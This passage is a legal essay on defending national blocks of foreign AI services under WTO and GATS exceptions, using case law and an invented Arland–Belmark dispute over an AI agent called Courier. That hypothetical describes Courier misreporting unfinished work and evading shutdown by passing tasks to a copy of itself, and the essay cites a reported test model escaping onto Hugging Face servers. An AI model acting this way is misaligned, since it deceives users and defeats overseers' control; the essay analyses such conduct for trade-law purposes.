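The United States then revised its guidelines and took part in talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again because the United States had not concluded an agreement and still set conditions for access to its market. In 2001, the WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It held that serious efforts in good faith to negotiate were enough, because otherwise any country in the talks could stop the United States from complying by refusing to sign. It also held that the United States could require foreign programmes to be "comparable in effectiveness"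 to its own, because this let each country choose a method that suited its circumstances.

The duty to negotiate can be reconciled with the betting ruling, in which the Appellate Body held that the United States did not have to consult Antigua. That holding concerned necessity, whereas the objection under the opening clause is to negotiating seriously with some countries and not others. Turtles also migrate through many countries' waters, so protecting them requires cooperation in a way that blocking sexual deepfakes does not. A government worried about an AI agent that could spread across computer networks would be closer to the position of the United States in the shrimp dispute.

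Equal treatment is the safer course. If a regulator spends six weeks helping an American developer fix a fault, it should offer similar help to a Chinese developer whose model has the same fault.

### When a domestic model fails the same test

The most obvious way for an AI block to fail is for the government to leave an equally dangerous domestic model online. The betting ruling suggests that the complaining government would need to show either that the law favours domestic models or that there is a pattern of uneven enforcement. Suppose a regulator tests 20 domestic and 20 foreign chatbots, and 10 in each group fail. If it blocks nine of the failed foreign chatbots and only one of the failed domestic ones, a panel would have good evidence of discrimination. If it blocks all 10 foreign chatbots and nine domestic ones, the one domestic chatbot left online would prove little, especially if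 the regulator could explain why.

A good explanation would concern the danger, such as the remaining domestic model being available only to a few laboratories. The number of people its developer employs would not be a good explanation, because their jobs do not make the model safer.

The government might say that it can inspect and fine domestic developers, but that only a block works on foreign ones. In a 1996 dispute over petrol standards, the United States similarly argued that it could not easily verify foreign refiners' data. The Appellate Body accepted that this was difficult, but objected that the United States had not fully explored cooperation with Venezuela and Brazil, and that it had considered the cost of stricter rules for its own refiners but not for foreign ones. A government that gives a domestic developer six months to fix its service, but blocks a foreign one immediately,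 would be open to both criticisms. It should at least ask the foreign developer to fix its service first, unless the danger is too urgent.

### Lists of banned countries

A list of banned countries is easier to administer than a safety test but much harder to defend. If a Chinese model passes every test that a permitted Canadian model passes, a country ban excludes it solely because of where it comes from, much as the United States excluded shrimp from some countries even when they were caught with turtle excluder devices. American hijacking tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 suggest that Chinese models differ enough from one another for this to happen.

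The government's best answer is that origin itself creates a risk that tests cannot detect. For example, it might show that a foreign government can secretly order developers to change their models. That would be a relevant difference between countries, but the ban would have to cover every country with similar powers. The argument would also be weaker for open-weight models. The foreign government could have had something hidden in them before release, but it could not alter copies already running on local servers.

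The proposal to certify countries instead of models faces a similar problem. A certification scheme would be easier to defend legally if it accepted comparably effective foreign supervision and let a developer from an uncertified country prove that its own model was safe.

### Exemptions for soldiers, researchers and favoured firms

The opening clause concerns discrimination between countries, so an exemption for certain users does not automatically violate it. If a state lets universities study any blocked model, whatever its origin, no country gains an advantage. The exemption also helps people understand and repair dangerous models, which fits the ban's safety aim.

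Whether an exemption for the army weakens the government's defence depends largely on the reason for the ban. If the problem is that a chatbot explains how to make explosives, letting trained soldiers use it does little harm. If the government says that the model deceives its users and might escape human control, giving it to the army increases the danger and casts doubt on the government's reasons. Article XIII of GATS may protect the army's choice of supplier, but a panel could still treat that choice as evidence when it judges the ban on public use.

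Exemptions for favoured firms are the hardest to justify. A government might let large banks keep using a blocked American model because replacing it would be expensive, while completely banning a Chinese model with the same fault. The cost of replacement is unrelated to safety, just as the Mercosur ruling was unrelated to the mosquito-borne diseases that Brazil's tyre ban was meant to prevent. A vague exemption for "trusted users" would also repeat the European Union's mistake with "subsistence" in its seal ban, because officials could use it to favour suppliers from particular countries.

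### China's rules on foreign AI services

Article 20 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI deals specifically with foreign services. As PwC quotes it, the article applies when a service from outside China does not meet Chinese laws or the measures themselves. The internet regulator must then notify the relevant authorities to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service. According to Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations.

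Article 20 is easier to defend than a ban on foreign models because it applies only to services that break the rules. *Key takeaways from China's finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023) notes that the measures do not expressly prohibit Chinese companies or consumers from using foreign services. The measures also exclude AI that companies and research institutions develop or use without offering it to the public. This exclusion fits an aim of protecting the public if it covers foreign models as well as Chinese ones.

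Much would depend on whether foreign developers can comply in practice. China requires services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). If Chinese officials approved domestic chatbots but never processed foreign applications, China could not rely on the neutral wording of its rules. If American developers had chosen not to apply, China could argue that their absence was a private choice, as the European Union argued about the Canadian Inuit. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, which would help that argument.

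China could also show that it enforces its rules at home. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (新华网, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign that began in April 2026 and whose targets included unregistered models. In the first phase, regulators took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and Huawei began checking AI registrations in its app store. A panel would want to know how many of these products were foreign, and what happened to the foreign and domestic ones.

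In the second phase, regulators told the operators of leading Chinese chatbots, including Doubao and Qwen, to check their services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). A complaining government could cite this if China blocked a foreign chatbot for the same fault without first giving its operator a chance to fix it. China would then have to explain the difference in treatment.

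Article 20 also has a procedural weakness, because it requires the regulator to notify other authorities but does not mention notifying the developer, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. China could cite its general laws on administrative review, but it would have to show that a foreign developer could use them in practice. GATS requires states to provide prompt review of administrative decisions affecting trade in services when an affected supplier asks.

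In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security also warned developers about relay services, unofficial intermediaries that give people in China access to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry's concerns included privacy breaches and illicit data trading. A warning restricts trade much less than a ban. If China banned these services, its stated reason would concern how the intermediaries handle data, not how the foreign models behave. It would therefore also need to ban intermediaries for Chinese models that leaked or sold data in the same way.

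### American proposals against Chinese AI

Some American proposals define the danger by country. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. The bill would not distinguish between safe and unsafe models, so a public morals defence would have very little chance under the opening clause. The United States would probably plead national security instead.

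The narrower No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. Its sponsors said they wanted to keep hostile governments out of federal systems. Because it covers only the government's own use of AI, Article XIII would protect most of it from challenge under GATS. If Congress extended the ban to the general public, that protection would no longer apply, and a Chinese developer could not escape the ban by making its model safer.

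### A rule that would pass

A government that wants its block to satisfy the opening clause should start by publishing a test that specifies which behaviour is unacceptable, how testers will look for it and how often a model may fail. Under a rule against "unsafe foreign AI", officials can decide case by case. They would have much less room to favour anyone if the rule said that a chatbot may give working instructions for explosives in no more than one of 1,000 test conversations.

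The regulator should apply the same threshold to every model that poses the same danger, including domestic ones, and make the same number of attempts on each. It should accept a foreign laboratory's results if that laboratory's methods are as effective as the regulator's. Any exemption should depend on a difference in risk, for example because the model is available only inside a secure laboratory.

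Before blocking a model, the regulator should send the developer the results and give it time to respond. In an emergency, it could block the model first and hear the developer within days. Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI two notices before it blocked Grok, which is much closer to what the shrimp ruling requires than blocking without notice. The final decision should give written reasons, and the developer should be able to challenge it before a court or another body independent of the regulator.

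The rule should also include a procedure for developers to return to the market. A developer that has repaired its model should be able to request a new test, receive the result by a fixed deadline and regain access if the model passes. Blocked domestic developers should have to meet the same conditions.

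## A ban on an unsafe frontier model, tested from start to finish

The test case is a dispute between two invented WTO members, Arland and Belmark. A company in Belmark runs Courier, an AI agent that books travel, pays bills and answers email. About 400,000 people in Arland use it over the internet. In its schedule, Arland has committed to full market access and national treatment for computer services supplied from abroad.

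Arland has a law against supplying the public with AI agents that deceive their users or evade shutdown. When its parliament debated the law, supporters said it was wrong to sell people a machine that lies to them. The country's AI safety institute publishes a test and runs it on the five most popular agents, two domestic and three foreign. Only one agent, Courier, fails. It reports finishing work it has not done in 38 of 200 tasks, when the limit is four. In 12 of 100 trials, it keeps working after the user tells it to stop, usually by passing the task to a second copy of itself.

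A university laboratory in a third country gets similar results, and 60 users in Arland hand over records in which Courier reports paying bills that it never paid. The institute sends its results to the developer, which denies that anything is wrong. Three weeks later, Arland orders internet providers and app stores to block Courier until it passes a new test. Belmark sues at the WTO.

### How the dispute would go

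No WTO tribunal has decided a case like this, so every prediction about it is a judgement, and the percentages are rough.

Belmark must first prove a breach. Its best argument is that Courier processes data, that Arland promised to admit data processing, and that a complete block sets the permitted quantity at zero. Arland's best reply is that it has excluded one faulty product and left the market open to any number of other suppliers. Arland could also argue that Courier provides travel agency and bookkeeping services, sectors Arland never opened, but this is weaker because the block covers the whole product. A panel would probably treat Courier as a computer service and find the zero-quota question difficult. A discrimination claim would not help Belmark much, since all five agents faced the same test and the other two foreign agents passed. Belmark has perhaps a 60% chance of proving a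 breach.

If Belmark's claim succeeds, Arland must show that the block protects public morals or public order. Arland would argue that charging people for an agent that lies about its work is close to fraud, and that its parliament took that view. Belmark would reply that "deception" is only the researchers' word for a software fault, and that nobody at the company meant to cheat anyone. This reply is less convincing once the company has seen the test results and kept selling the agent. Arland would also cite the shutdown trials as evidence of a threat to public order, but 12 failures in a laboratory may not prove a serious threat to society. The panel would most likely accept the argument about deception and leave the shutdown question undecided. Arland has about an 85% chance of succeeding at this step.

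On necessity, suppose that a year later 30,000 people in Arland still reach Courier through VPNs, while everyone else uses an agent that passed or none at all. The number of people exposed has fallen by 92.5%, so the ban contributes strongly to its objective. Belmark's best argument is that Arland could have required a warning and made Courier ask for confirmation before each payment. Arland can answer that confirmation prevents unwanted payments, but Courier's fault is that it reports payments it never made. A warning would leave users to check every report themselves. Arland also cannot get the developer to repair a fault it denies. The ban would probably pass the necessity test (about a 75% chance).

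Under the opening clause, Belmark would point out that the institute tested only five of the roughly 30 agents on sale, so an untested domestic agent with the same fault could still be online. Arland would reply that those five have 90% of all users and that it is testing the others in order of size. A panel would probably accept this explanation, because it concerns the danger to the public, as long as the testing had continued. Arland's chance of success here is about 70%.

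### Changing one fact at a time

If a domestic agent called Valet failed the same test and Arland left it online, Belmark would have a strong discrimination claim and would no longer need the argument about a zero quota. The defence would almost certainly fail under the opening clause. Arland could say that Valet's developer is repairing it under the institute's supervision, but would have to show that it had offered Courier's developer the same arrangement. It would also be harder to prove that the ban is necessary, because people who switched from Courier to Valet would be no safer.

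If Courier is an open-weight model, necessity is the part of the analysis that changes most. Suppose 120,000 former users switch to downloaded copies. Together with the VPN users, 150,000 people remain exposed, so exposure falls by 62.5% instead of 92.5%. That is probably still enough, but Arland must also deal with local companies that run copies of Courier for customers. If it blocks the service from Belmark but lets local companies sell the same model, it will be in the same position as if it had left Valet online. It should prohibit anyone from offering the model to the public, even though some people will still run it privately.

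How much these copies matter depends on the reason for the block. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) recounts that Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, after the company gave inadequate answers to its questions and claimed that EU law did not apply to it. The authority was concerned about personal data. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model on their own computer need not send the company any data, but a downloaded copy of Courier would still lie to its user.

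An offer to fix Courier would also change the result on necessity. Suppose the developer admits the fault and reports that an updated version made false claims in only three of 200 tasks. Arland could keep the block for the few weeks its institute needs to repeat both tests. If the new version passes, allowing it would be a less restrictive alternative, and a panel would probably find the continued block unnecessary. Arland might object that Courier had only learned to recognise the test. It would need evidence of this, such as records of the new version lying to users abroad, because otherwise it could make the same objection to every agent it allows.

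Without the university's results and the users' records, Arland would have to rely on its institute's test alone. The model failed 38 of the 200 tasks, so its true failure rate is probably between 14% and 24%, far above the 2% limit. But these figures do not show whether the tasks were realistic or whether the institute tested the version that the public uses. Belmark would commission its own test, and if its laboratory counted only five failures, the panel's experts would have to work out why the results differed. Arland would have about an even chance of proving the ban necessary if it handed over the transcripts and let Belmark's experts repeat the test. It would probably fail if it kept the test secret.

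An order that gave "not aligned with our values" as its only reason would probably fail at the public morals step, because Arland would have to say which values it meant. Even aims more specific than that did not persuade the panel in the dispute over American clean energy tax credits. Those aims included reducing reliance on China and encouraging market-oriented outcomes, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *World Trade Organization strikes down climate industrial strategy again*.

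Self-driving cars show that moral values differ between countries and that a government can still state them precisely. The Moral Machine experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People in East Asia had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than people in Europe and North America. A German ethics commission has issued 20 rules for automated driving, one of which forbids choosing between potential victims by features such as age, sex or physical condition. A carmaker can follow that rule and a panel can check whether a car breaks it, which would not be possible if the rule referred only to "our values".

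Such a vague reason would also make a panel look harder for a commercial motive. After the tax credit ruling, USTR complained that the WTO had faulted US actions "to Reindustrialize Our Economy". If Arland's trade minister welcomed the block on Courier in similar terms, the panel would have reason to doubt the moral explanation.

Suppose instead that Courier has harmed nobody, and Arland blocks it because it fears that a later version will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Arland's main evidence would be the 12 shutdown failures, which are stronger evidence than a theoretical paper because they concern this product. But a block in Arland would not stop the developer from training Courier in Belmark, so Arland would probably lose on necessity. A narrower ban on using such agents in banks and power stations would have a better chance.

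The precautionary principle would help Arland only a little. Druzin and colleagues note that the European Union's General Court extended the principle from the environment to health and consumer safety and recognised it as a general principle of EU law. If Arland belonged to the EU, it could cite this to show that it tolerates very little risk of irreversible harm, but it would still have to prove that the block helps. Druzin and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argues that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment.

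### What scholars of trade and AI have argued

To support its reading of Arland's schedule, Belmark could cite *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, in which Chen (2025) argues that existing commitments presumptively cover services delivered by AI, even if the negotiators did not foresee them. Soprana, in a thesis on AI policies and trade law, likewise concludes that rules aimed at AI come under GATS if they affect trade in services. But Chen also thinks that the division into sectors suits AI badly, because a single system may provide transport, financial, legal and health services. Arland could use this to argue that Courier is a travel agent.

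Scholars disagree more about whether a harmful AI product is "like" a harmless one. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on sanctions against the misuse of AI, suggests that the two may not be alike because consumers have different habits and preferences. It compares an app that collects data for racial profiling with one that does not. Chen finds likeness uncertain and pays more attention to competition. For example, an AI translation tool and a human translator both give the customer a translated text, and governments want to protect the translator because the two compete. Chen's reasoning fits Courier better, because Courier's users chose it over other agents for the same tasks and most did not know that it lied.

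The two main works on public morals and AI date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Mishra (2021), in *International Trade Law and Data Ethics*, argues that the exception can generally cover rules that make companies answer for their algorithms or design their systems to respect human rights. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* goes further: it considers concerns about fundamental rights or national security "very likely" to count as public morals, and suggests that a state could prove them with constitutional laws or parliamentary records. The tax credit ruling makes this look too optimistic, because similar evidence did not save two of the American standards. Mishra's narrower claim holds up better, and Arland's law against deceptive agents fits it well.

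Chen is more doubtful about the exceptions, but is considering a different harm, the loss of jobs. Chen finds it unclear which exception, if any, could justify restricting AI to protect jobs, and therefore proposes a new safeguard that would let states limit AI services when they cause heavy job losses. Arland does not need this safeguard because it objects to lying, not to competition.

The existing law closest to Arland's is probably the ban in the European Union's AI Act on AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulation or deception. Fang concludes in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性* that the Act's prohibitions may conflict with GATS, but that the GATS exceptions can excuse them in specific circumstances.

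*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* relies on the existing necessity tests to catch protectionism. Mishra is less confident that panels can identify a government's real reasons or tell whether a technical rule works. For instance, forcing a company to reveal its source code may not explain why an algorithm reached a particular decision. Mishra would still have panels concentrate on such technical questions, with help from experts, because moral questions are more sensitive and panels have no mandate to choose a country's ethics for it. That approach would suit Arland, whose best evidence is technical.

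Belmark might propose that the AI industry certify its own agents. Mishra expects panels to treat industry standards as an addition to government rules at best, partly because states may doubt standards written without enough public oversight. Poorer countries may also find certification too expensive to monitor. Mishra thinks this could change as verification improves, especially if companies develop it with regulators.

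Mishra, Chen and the chapter on sanctions do not deal with alignment itself. The chapter is mostly about governments using AI for surveillance, racial profiling and espionage, where the AI may do exactly what its operators want, as may the system in Chen's example that replaces call-centre workers. Mishra comes closest by discussing tools that check in advance whether a program meets its specification. But such tools require someone to specify what the program should do and then test whether it does, and both are difficult for an agent as general as Courier, which may also behave differently when it detects a test.

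### Two successes in 48 attempts

States have rarely won with any of the general exceptions. In *WTO General Exceptions*, Rangel (2022) counted 48 attempts to use the exceptions in GATT and GATS and found that two succeeded. Rangel did the count for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants to rewrite the trade rules. One of the group's directors called the existing rules "not fit for purpose" in *WTO Ruling Against Biden-Era Clean Energy Policies Undermines Climate Action*, its response to the tax credit ruling. The group therefore has a reason to publicise a low figure, but Rangel lists the cases, so others can check them.

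The count covers WTO disputes from 1995 to 2021 and includes a defence only if the final tribunal found a breach. Tribunals never examined eight of the 48 defences. Of the other 40, nine failed because the measure did not fit the aim of the exception, 17 because it was not necessary for that aim or sufficiently related to it, and 12 under the opening clause. The United States made the two successful defences, both concerning natural resources, in the disputes over shrimp and sea turtles (2001) and "dolphin-safe" tuna labels (2018).

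| Facts | Aim | Necessity | Even application | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arland's original block | 85% | 75% | 70% | 45% |
| Faulty domestic agent stays online | 80% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Open weights, local copies also banned | 85% | 60% | 65% | 33% |
| Working fix refused | 85% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| One government test, open to checking | 85% | 50% | 65% | 28% |
| "Not aligned with our values" | 25% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
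| Feared catastrophe | 70% | 30% | 65% | 14% |
| Rangel's 40 examined defences | 78% | 45% | 14% | 5% |

The last row shows how many of the defences that reached each step passed it. The other rows are rough judgements of Arland's chances if Belmark has proved a breach. In the original case, Arland will probably pass each step, but it has to pass all three, so its defence is slightly more likely to fail than succeed (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.45). Arland would also win if Belmark failed to prove a breach, which brings its overall chance of winning to about 67% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45).

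These estimates are much higher than the historical record would suggest because the invented facts favour Arland, which tested domestic and foreign agents alike, published its limits and gave notice. The record is still a reason to lower the estimates, especially for the opening clause, where only two of 14 defences survived. It also reveals a weakness in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, which concludes that sanctions can succeed under the public morals exception if they meet the other requirements. Of the 38 examined defences that failed, 29 failed on those requirements.

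Rangel's figure can still make the exceptions look less useful than they are. Rangel compares the exceptions' 96% failure rate with the 91% of all WTO disputes that defending states lose. But the 91% is based on all disputes, including those that states won because they had broken no promise, which Rangel's count leaves out. The French asbestos ban, for example, is missing from the count because the Appellate Body found no breach, although it also agreed that the ban met the requirements of the health exception.

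Rangel counts each paragraph of the exceptions separately, so the 48 attempts come from fewer than 48 disputes. One Indonesian dispute accounts for three of the 12 failures under the opening clause. The panel in that dispute had skipped the earlier steps, so Rangel assumed that Indonesia had passed them. Governments also tend to bring cases they expect to win. The Grok blocks of January 2026 went unchallenged, so they would not appear in such a count even if they fully complied with the rules.

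The record is worse if we count only public morals and public order defences. Rangel's lists include eight that tribunals examined, and none succeeded. Four failed on necessity and four under the opening clause, including two from the betting dispute. The tax credit ruling adds a ninth failure, and the first over the measure's aim. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that 24 WTO members reserved the right to take part in the tax credit dispute as third parties.

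Rangel blames the opening clause for much of the failure, arguing that tribunals ignore the compromises governments must make to pass laws. Rangel favours a proposal by the law professor Timothy Meyer that would let uneven treatment defeat a defence only if discrimination was the measure's main objective. Arland might then leave Valet online if it had exempted the agent only to win a few votes in parliament. But the same rule would let a government protect a national AI champion as long as safety was its larger motive.

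Both successful defences came after the United States had lost, changed its rules and defended them again. If Arland lost only because it had not tested the smaller domestic agents, it could test them, block any that failed and defend the ban again with a much stronger case.

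## Other legal grounds for the same block

A government that blocks an AI service can defend itself on grounds other than public morals, and it can plead several in the same dispute. Article XIV of GATS also excuses measures necessary to protect life and health (paragraph (b)) or to secure compliance with domestic law (paragraph (c)). Both are subject to the same necessity test and opening clause as the public morals defence. Article XIV bis, which covers security, has no opening clause and leaves more to the state's own judgement.

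### Life and health

Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Here the state must show that a risk exists, which it need not do under public morals, but it does not have to quantify the risk.

The protection of life and health is a suitable ground for blocking a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The state could submit as evidence the conversations, psychiatrists' opinions and the records of any users who hurt themselves. No WTO tribunal has ruled on a chatbot's effect on mental health, but a panel would very probably accept that suicide is a matter of life and health.

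Biological misuse is harder to prove, because the state has to show that the model gives would-be attackers real help. A block may also do little to stop an infectious virus, which could arrive from a country where the model is still available. A block makes more sense against poisoning, since poisoners usually live near their victims.

In 1990, a GATT panel rejected Thailand's health defence for restricting cigarette imports while its state monopoly went on selling its own. Thailand argued that additives might make American cigarettes more harmful, and that foreign brands would attract women and young people to smoking. The panel accepted that smoking was a serious health risk but found the restriction unnecessary, because Thailand could instead have made all companies disclose their ingredients, prohibited harmful additives and banned cigarette advertising. A government that blocked foreign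 companion chatbots to protect teenagers, but allowed domestic ones to stay on sale, would probably lose for the same reason.

### Compliance with domestic law

Paragraph (c) covers measures necessary to secure compliance with laws that are "not inconsistent with" GATS, and gives privacy, safety and the prevention of deceptive and fraudulent practices as examples. The state has to identify the law, show that it is consistent with GATS, and show that the block enforces a duty under it. A strategy paper that calls for trustworthy AI would not qualify, because it imposes no duty on developers.

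The United States also relied on paragraph (c) in the betting dispute, citing a statute against organised crime. The panel rejected this defence because the United States had not consulted Antigua. The Appellate Body overturned that finding too, but did not decide whether paragraph (c) justified the ban.

A government cannot pass a law against foreign AI and then defend a block as enforcement of that law, because paragraph (c) requires the underlying law to comply with GATS. Even a neutral law could breach GATS. Arland, the invented country that blocked the AI agent Courier, prohibits all agents that deceive their users. If a panel treated this prohibition as a zero quota, the law would breach GATS, and Arland would have to justify it on public morals grounds because paragraph (c) would not apply. Privacy laws rarely have this problem, since they regulate how companies handle data and do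 not close a market.

### The DeepSeek privacy blocks

Italy's action against DeepSeek would fit paragraph (c) well. The order, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that the regulator sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The two Chinese companies behind the service replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and did not fall under EU data protection law. The regulator found that the website still worked and registered users could log in, so it concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy.

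The regulator also found that DeepSeek had broken EU law in several ways. Its privacy policy was only in English and left out required information, including the legal basis for each use of people's data. DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards, had not appointed a representative in the EU, and had not properly answered the regulator's questions. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It called this limit "definitive" but left its investigation open and reserved the right to make further decisions.

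As of August 2026, the published order carried no note that the regulator had withdrawn it. But since the order was issued, another Italian authority has dealt with DeepSeek as a service that Italians use. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the operator of a chatbot called NOVA AI over "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. It closed all three cases without finding an infringement after the companies promised clearer warnings, including permanent ones in Italian below the chat window. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* dates the DeepSeek decision to 16 December 2025.

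These commitments would be weak evidence that a milder measure than the privacy order was available, because a warning about false answers does not protect personal data. If China challenged the order, it would do better to argue that the privacy regulator could have sought similar commitments on personal data, since DeepSeek was negotiating with Italian officials by late 2025.

China could also complain of uneven treatment. In July 2026, the same regulator fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. The regulator found inadequate privacy information, a representative appointed late and weak protection for children, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). Italy could answer that the American company had at least appointed a representative, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to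 it. It could also note that in 2023 the regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data through ChatGPT.

South Korea took a milder course. DeepSeek's apps became unavailable in the country's app stores on 15 February 2025 while the company worked with the privacy regulator, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). In April, the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission and had no safeguards for the data of children under 14, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). By then, the company had added age checks and fixed several security flaws.

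The regulator gave DeepSeek 10 days to accept its recommendations. If DeepSeek accepted them, they would become equivalent to a formal order, and it would have to report its progress within 60 days (Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025)). DeepSeek accepted them in part and published a privacy policy in Korean, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped.

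Asia Business Daily reports that DeepSeek accepted a recommendation to suspend downloads, so South Korea might deny that it had imposed a measure. This argument may not work, because in 1988 a GATT panel treated the Japanese government's non-binding guidance to chip exporters as a state measure on the grounds that it worked much like a mandatory one.

China could cite South Korea, whose regulator obtained changes and then let the app return. This does not show that Italy could have done the same in January 2025, because DeepSeek was cooperating with South Korea but had told Italy that EU law did not apply. Once DeepSeek complied with EU law, Italy would find it very hard to defend a continued ban under paragraph (c), even if the model remained easy to misuse.

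### Security and the need for an emergency

Article XIV bis of GATS lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to services that supply armed forces or to nuclear materials, or be taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". GATT and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property contain very similar exceptions. All the rulings so far concern those two agreements, but a panel would probably read GATS the same way.

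Svetlicinii and Su (2024) argue in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* that a state relying on the GATT version of the military category must prove that the restricted items are traded for military use. By that reasoning, a government could stop a developer from serving a foreign army, but it could not block a public chatbot merely because soldiers might find it useful. Most AI blocks would therefore depend on an emergency.

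The leading ruling is the WTO panel report *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could not review a security measure, and the panel rejected this. It held that the words "which it considers" do not let a state decide for itself whether an emergency exists, because the state's trade obligations would then depend on its own will.

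The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to military interests or interests in law and public order. The state must also act during the emergency.

The state defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel commercial interests as security interests. It must describe those interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the emergency resembles war, the more detail it must give. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting those interests. If it is, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary, and the panel does not look for milder alternatives.

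Russia won with very little argument. It described the emergency only indirectly, by asking the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory", which was enough because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

The plausibility requirement still rules out some measures. In 2020, a panel accepted that the break in relations between Saudi Arabia and Qatar was an emergency, and that Saudi Arabia could stop Saudi lawyers from working for a Qatari broadcaster. But it saw no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's programmes. A government that blocked a foreign music generator during a border conflict might also struggle to show a connection to its security.

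In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and over a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". In the labelling dispute, the panel concluded that the exception is "not entirely self-judging" (WTO, 2022). It described an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in international relations, a stricter definition than the one in the Russian case. The South China Morning Post quotes the panel's finding that concern about human rights in Hong Kong had not reached the "requisite gravity".

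### Why the United States rejects review

The United States believes each state must judge its own security. In the labelling dispute, USTR argued that a panel can never find a security measure inconsistent with WTO rules and so has no recommendation to make. After losing, the United States said it "does not intend to remove the marking requirement", according to The Spokesman-Review. The blog post *If I were an Appellate Body* (2023) argues that these American positions, and the country's loss of faith in WTO tribunals, are essential to understanding the 2022 rulings.

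The American view has some force for AI, because a trade panel has no intelligence service and a government may know about a planned attack that it cannot discuss. But if a government could excuse any ban by mentioning security, a promise to admit foreign AI services would mean little. The treaties already address part of this problem by letting a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, no panel has explicitly settled how this right affects a state's defence.

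The American order against DeepSeek in October 2026 would hardly test the exception. It required 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove its software, because of fears that federal data could reach China (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory (Zhang, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, 2026). But most of the order concerns the government's own purchases, which are largely exempt from GATS rules.

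If the United States extended the order to the public, it would need to show an emergency in its relations with China. It could not rely on a commercial grievance such as "distilling", the copying of American models' abilities. US firms have long alleged such copying, as Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*. Australia's exclusion of China's Huawei from its 5G networks raised similar doubts. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* cites Zhou and Kong, who consider that ban unjustifiable under WTO law, and Voon, who thinks Australia would face significant challenges in defending it.

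### Cyberattacks and runaway models

If one government used an AI model to shut down another country's hospitals, the victim could very probably rely on Article XIV bis, because the attack would threaten its defence and bring the two countries close to conflict. The victim could block the model and, if it explained the danger, other AI services that the attacker might use.

Criminals could do the same damage with the same model without creating an emergency in international relations. The victim country would have a strong interest in law and public order, but its relations with the developer's home country might be good if that country's government helped to catch the criminals.

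An AI system can also cause harm that nobody intends. In *hugging face*, Masnick and Moody link to reports from July 2026 that an OpenAI test model escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two firms worked together on the response, and nothing about the incident resembles a crisis between states.

A far larger incident, in which a runaway model disabled power and payments in several countries, might qualify. The panel in the Russian case mentioned instability "engulfing" a state and counted fighting between a government and private armed groups as war, so its definition does not seem to require two hostile states. Under the stricter definition from the labelling dispute, the blocking state would probably have to show that relations had nearly broken down, perhaps because the developer's home government refused to shut the model down. A panel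 would be reluctant to insist on this during such an emergency.

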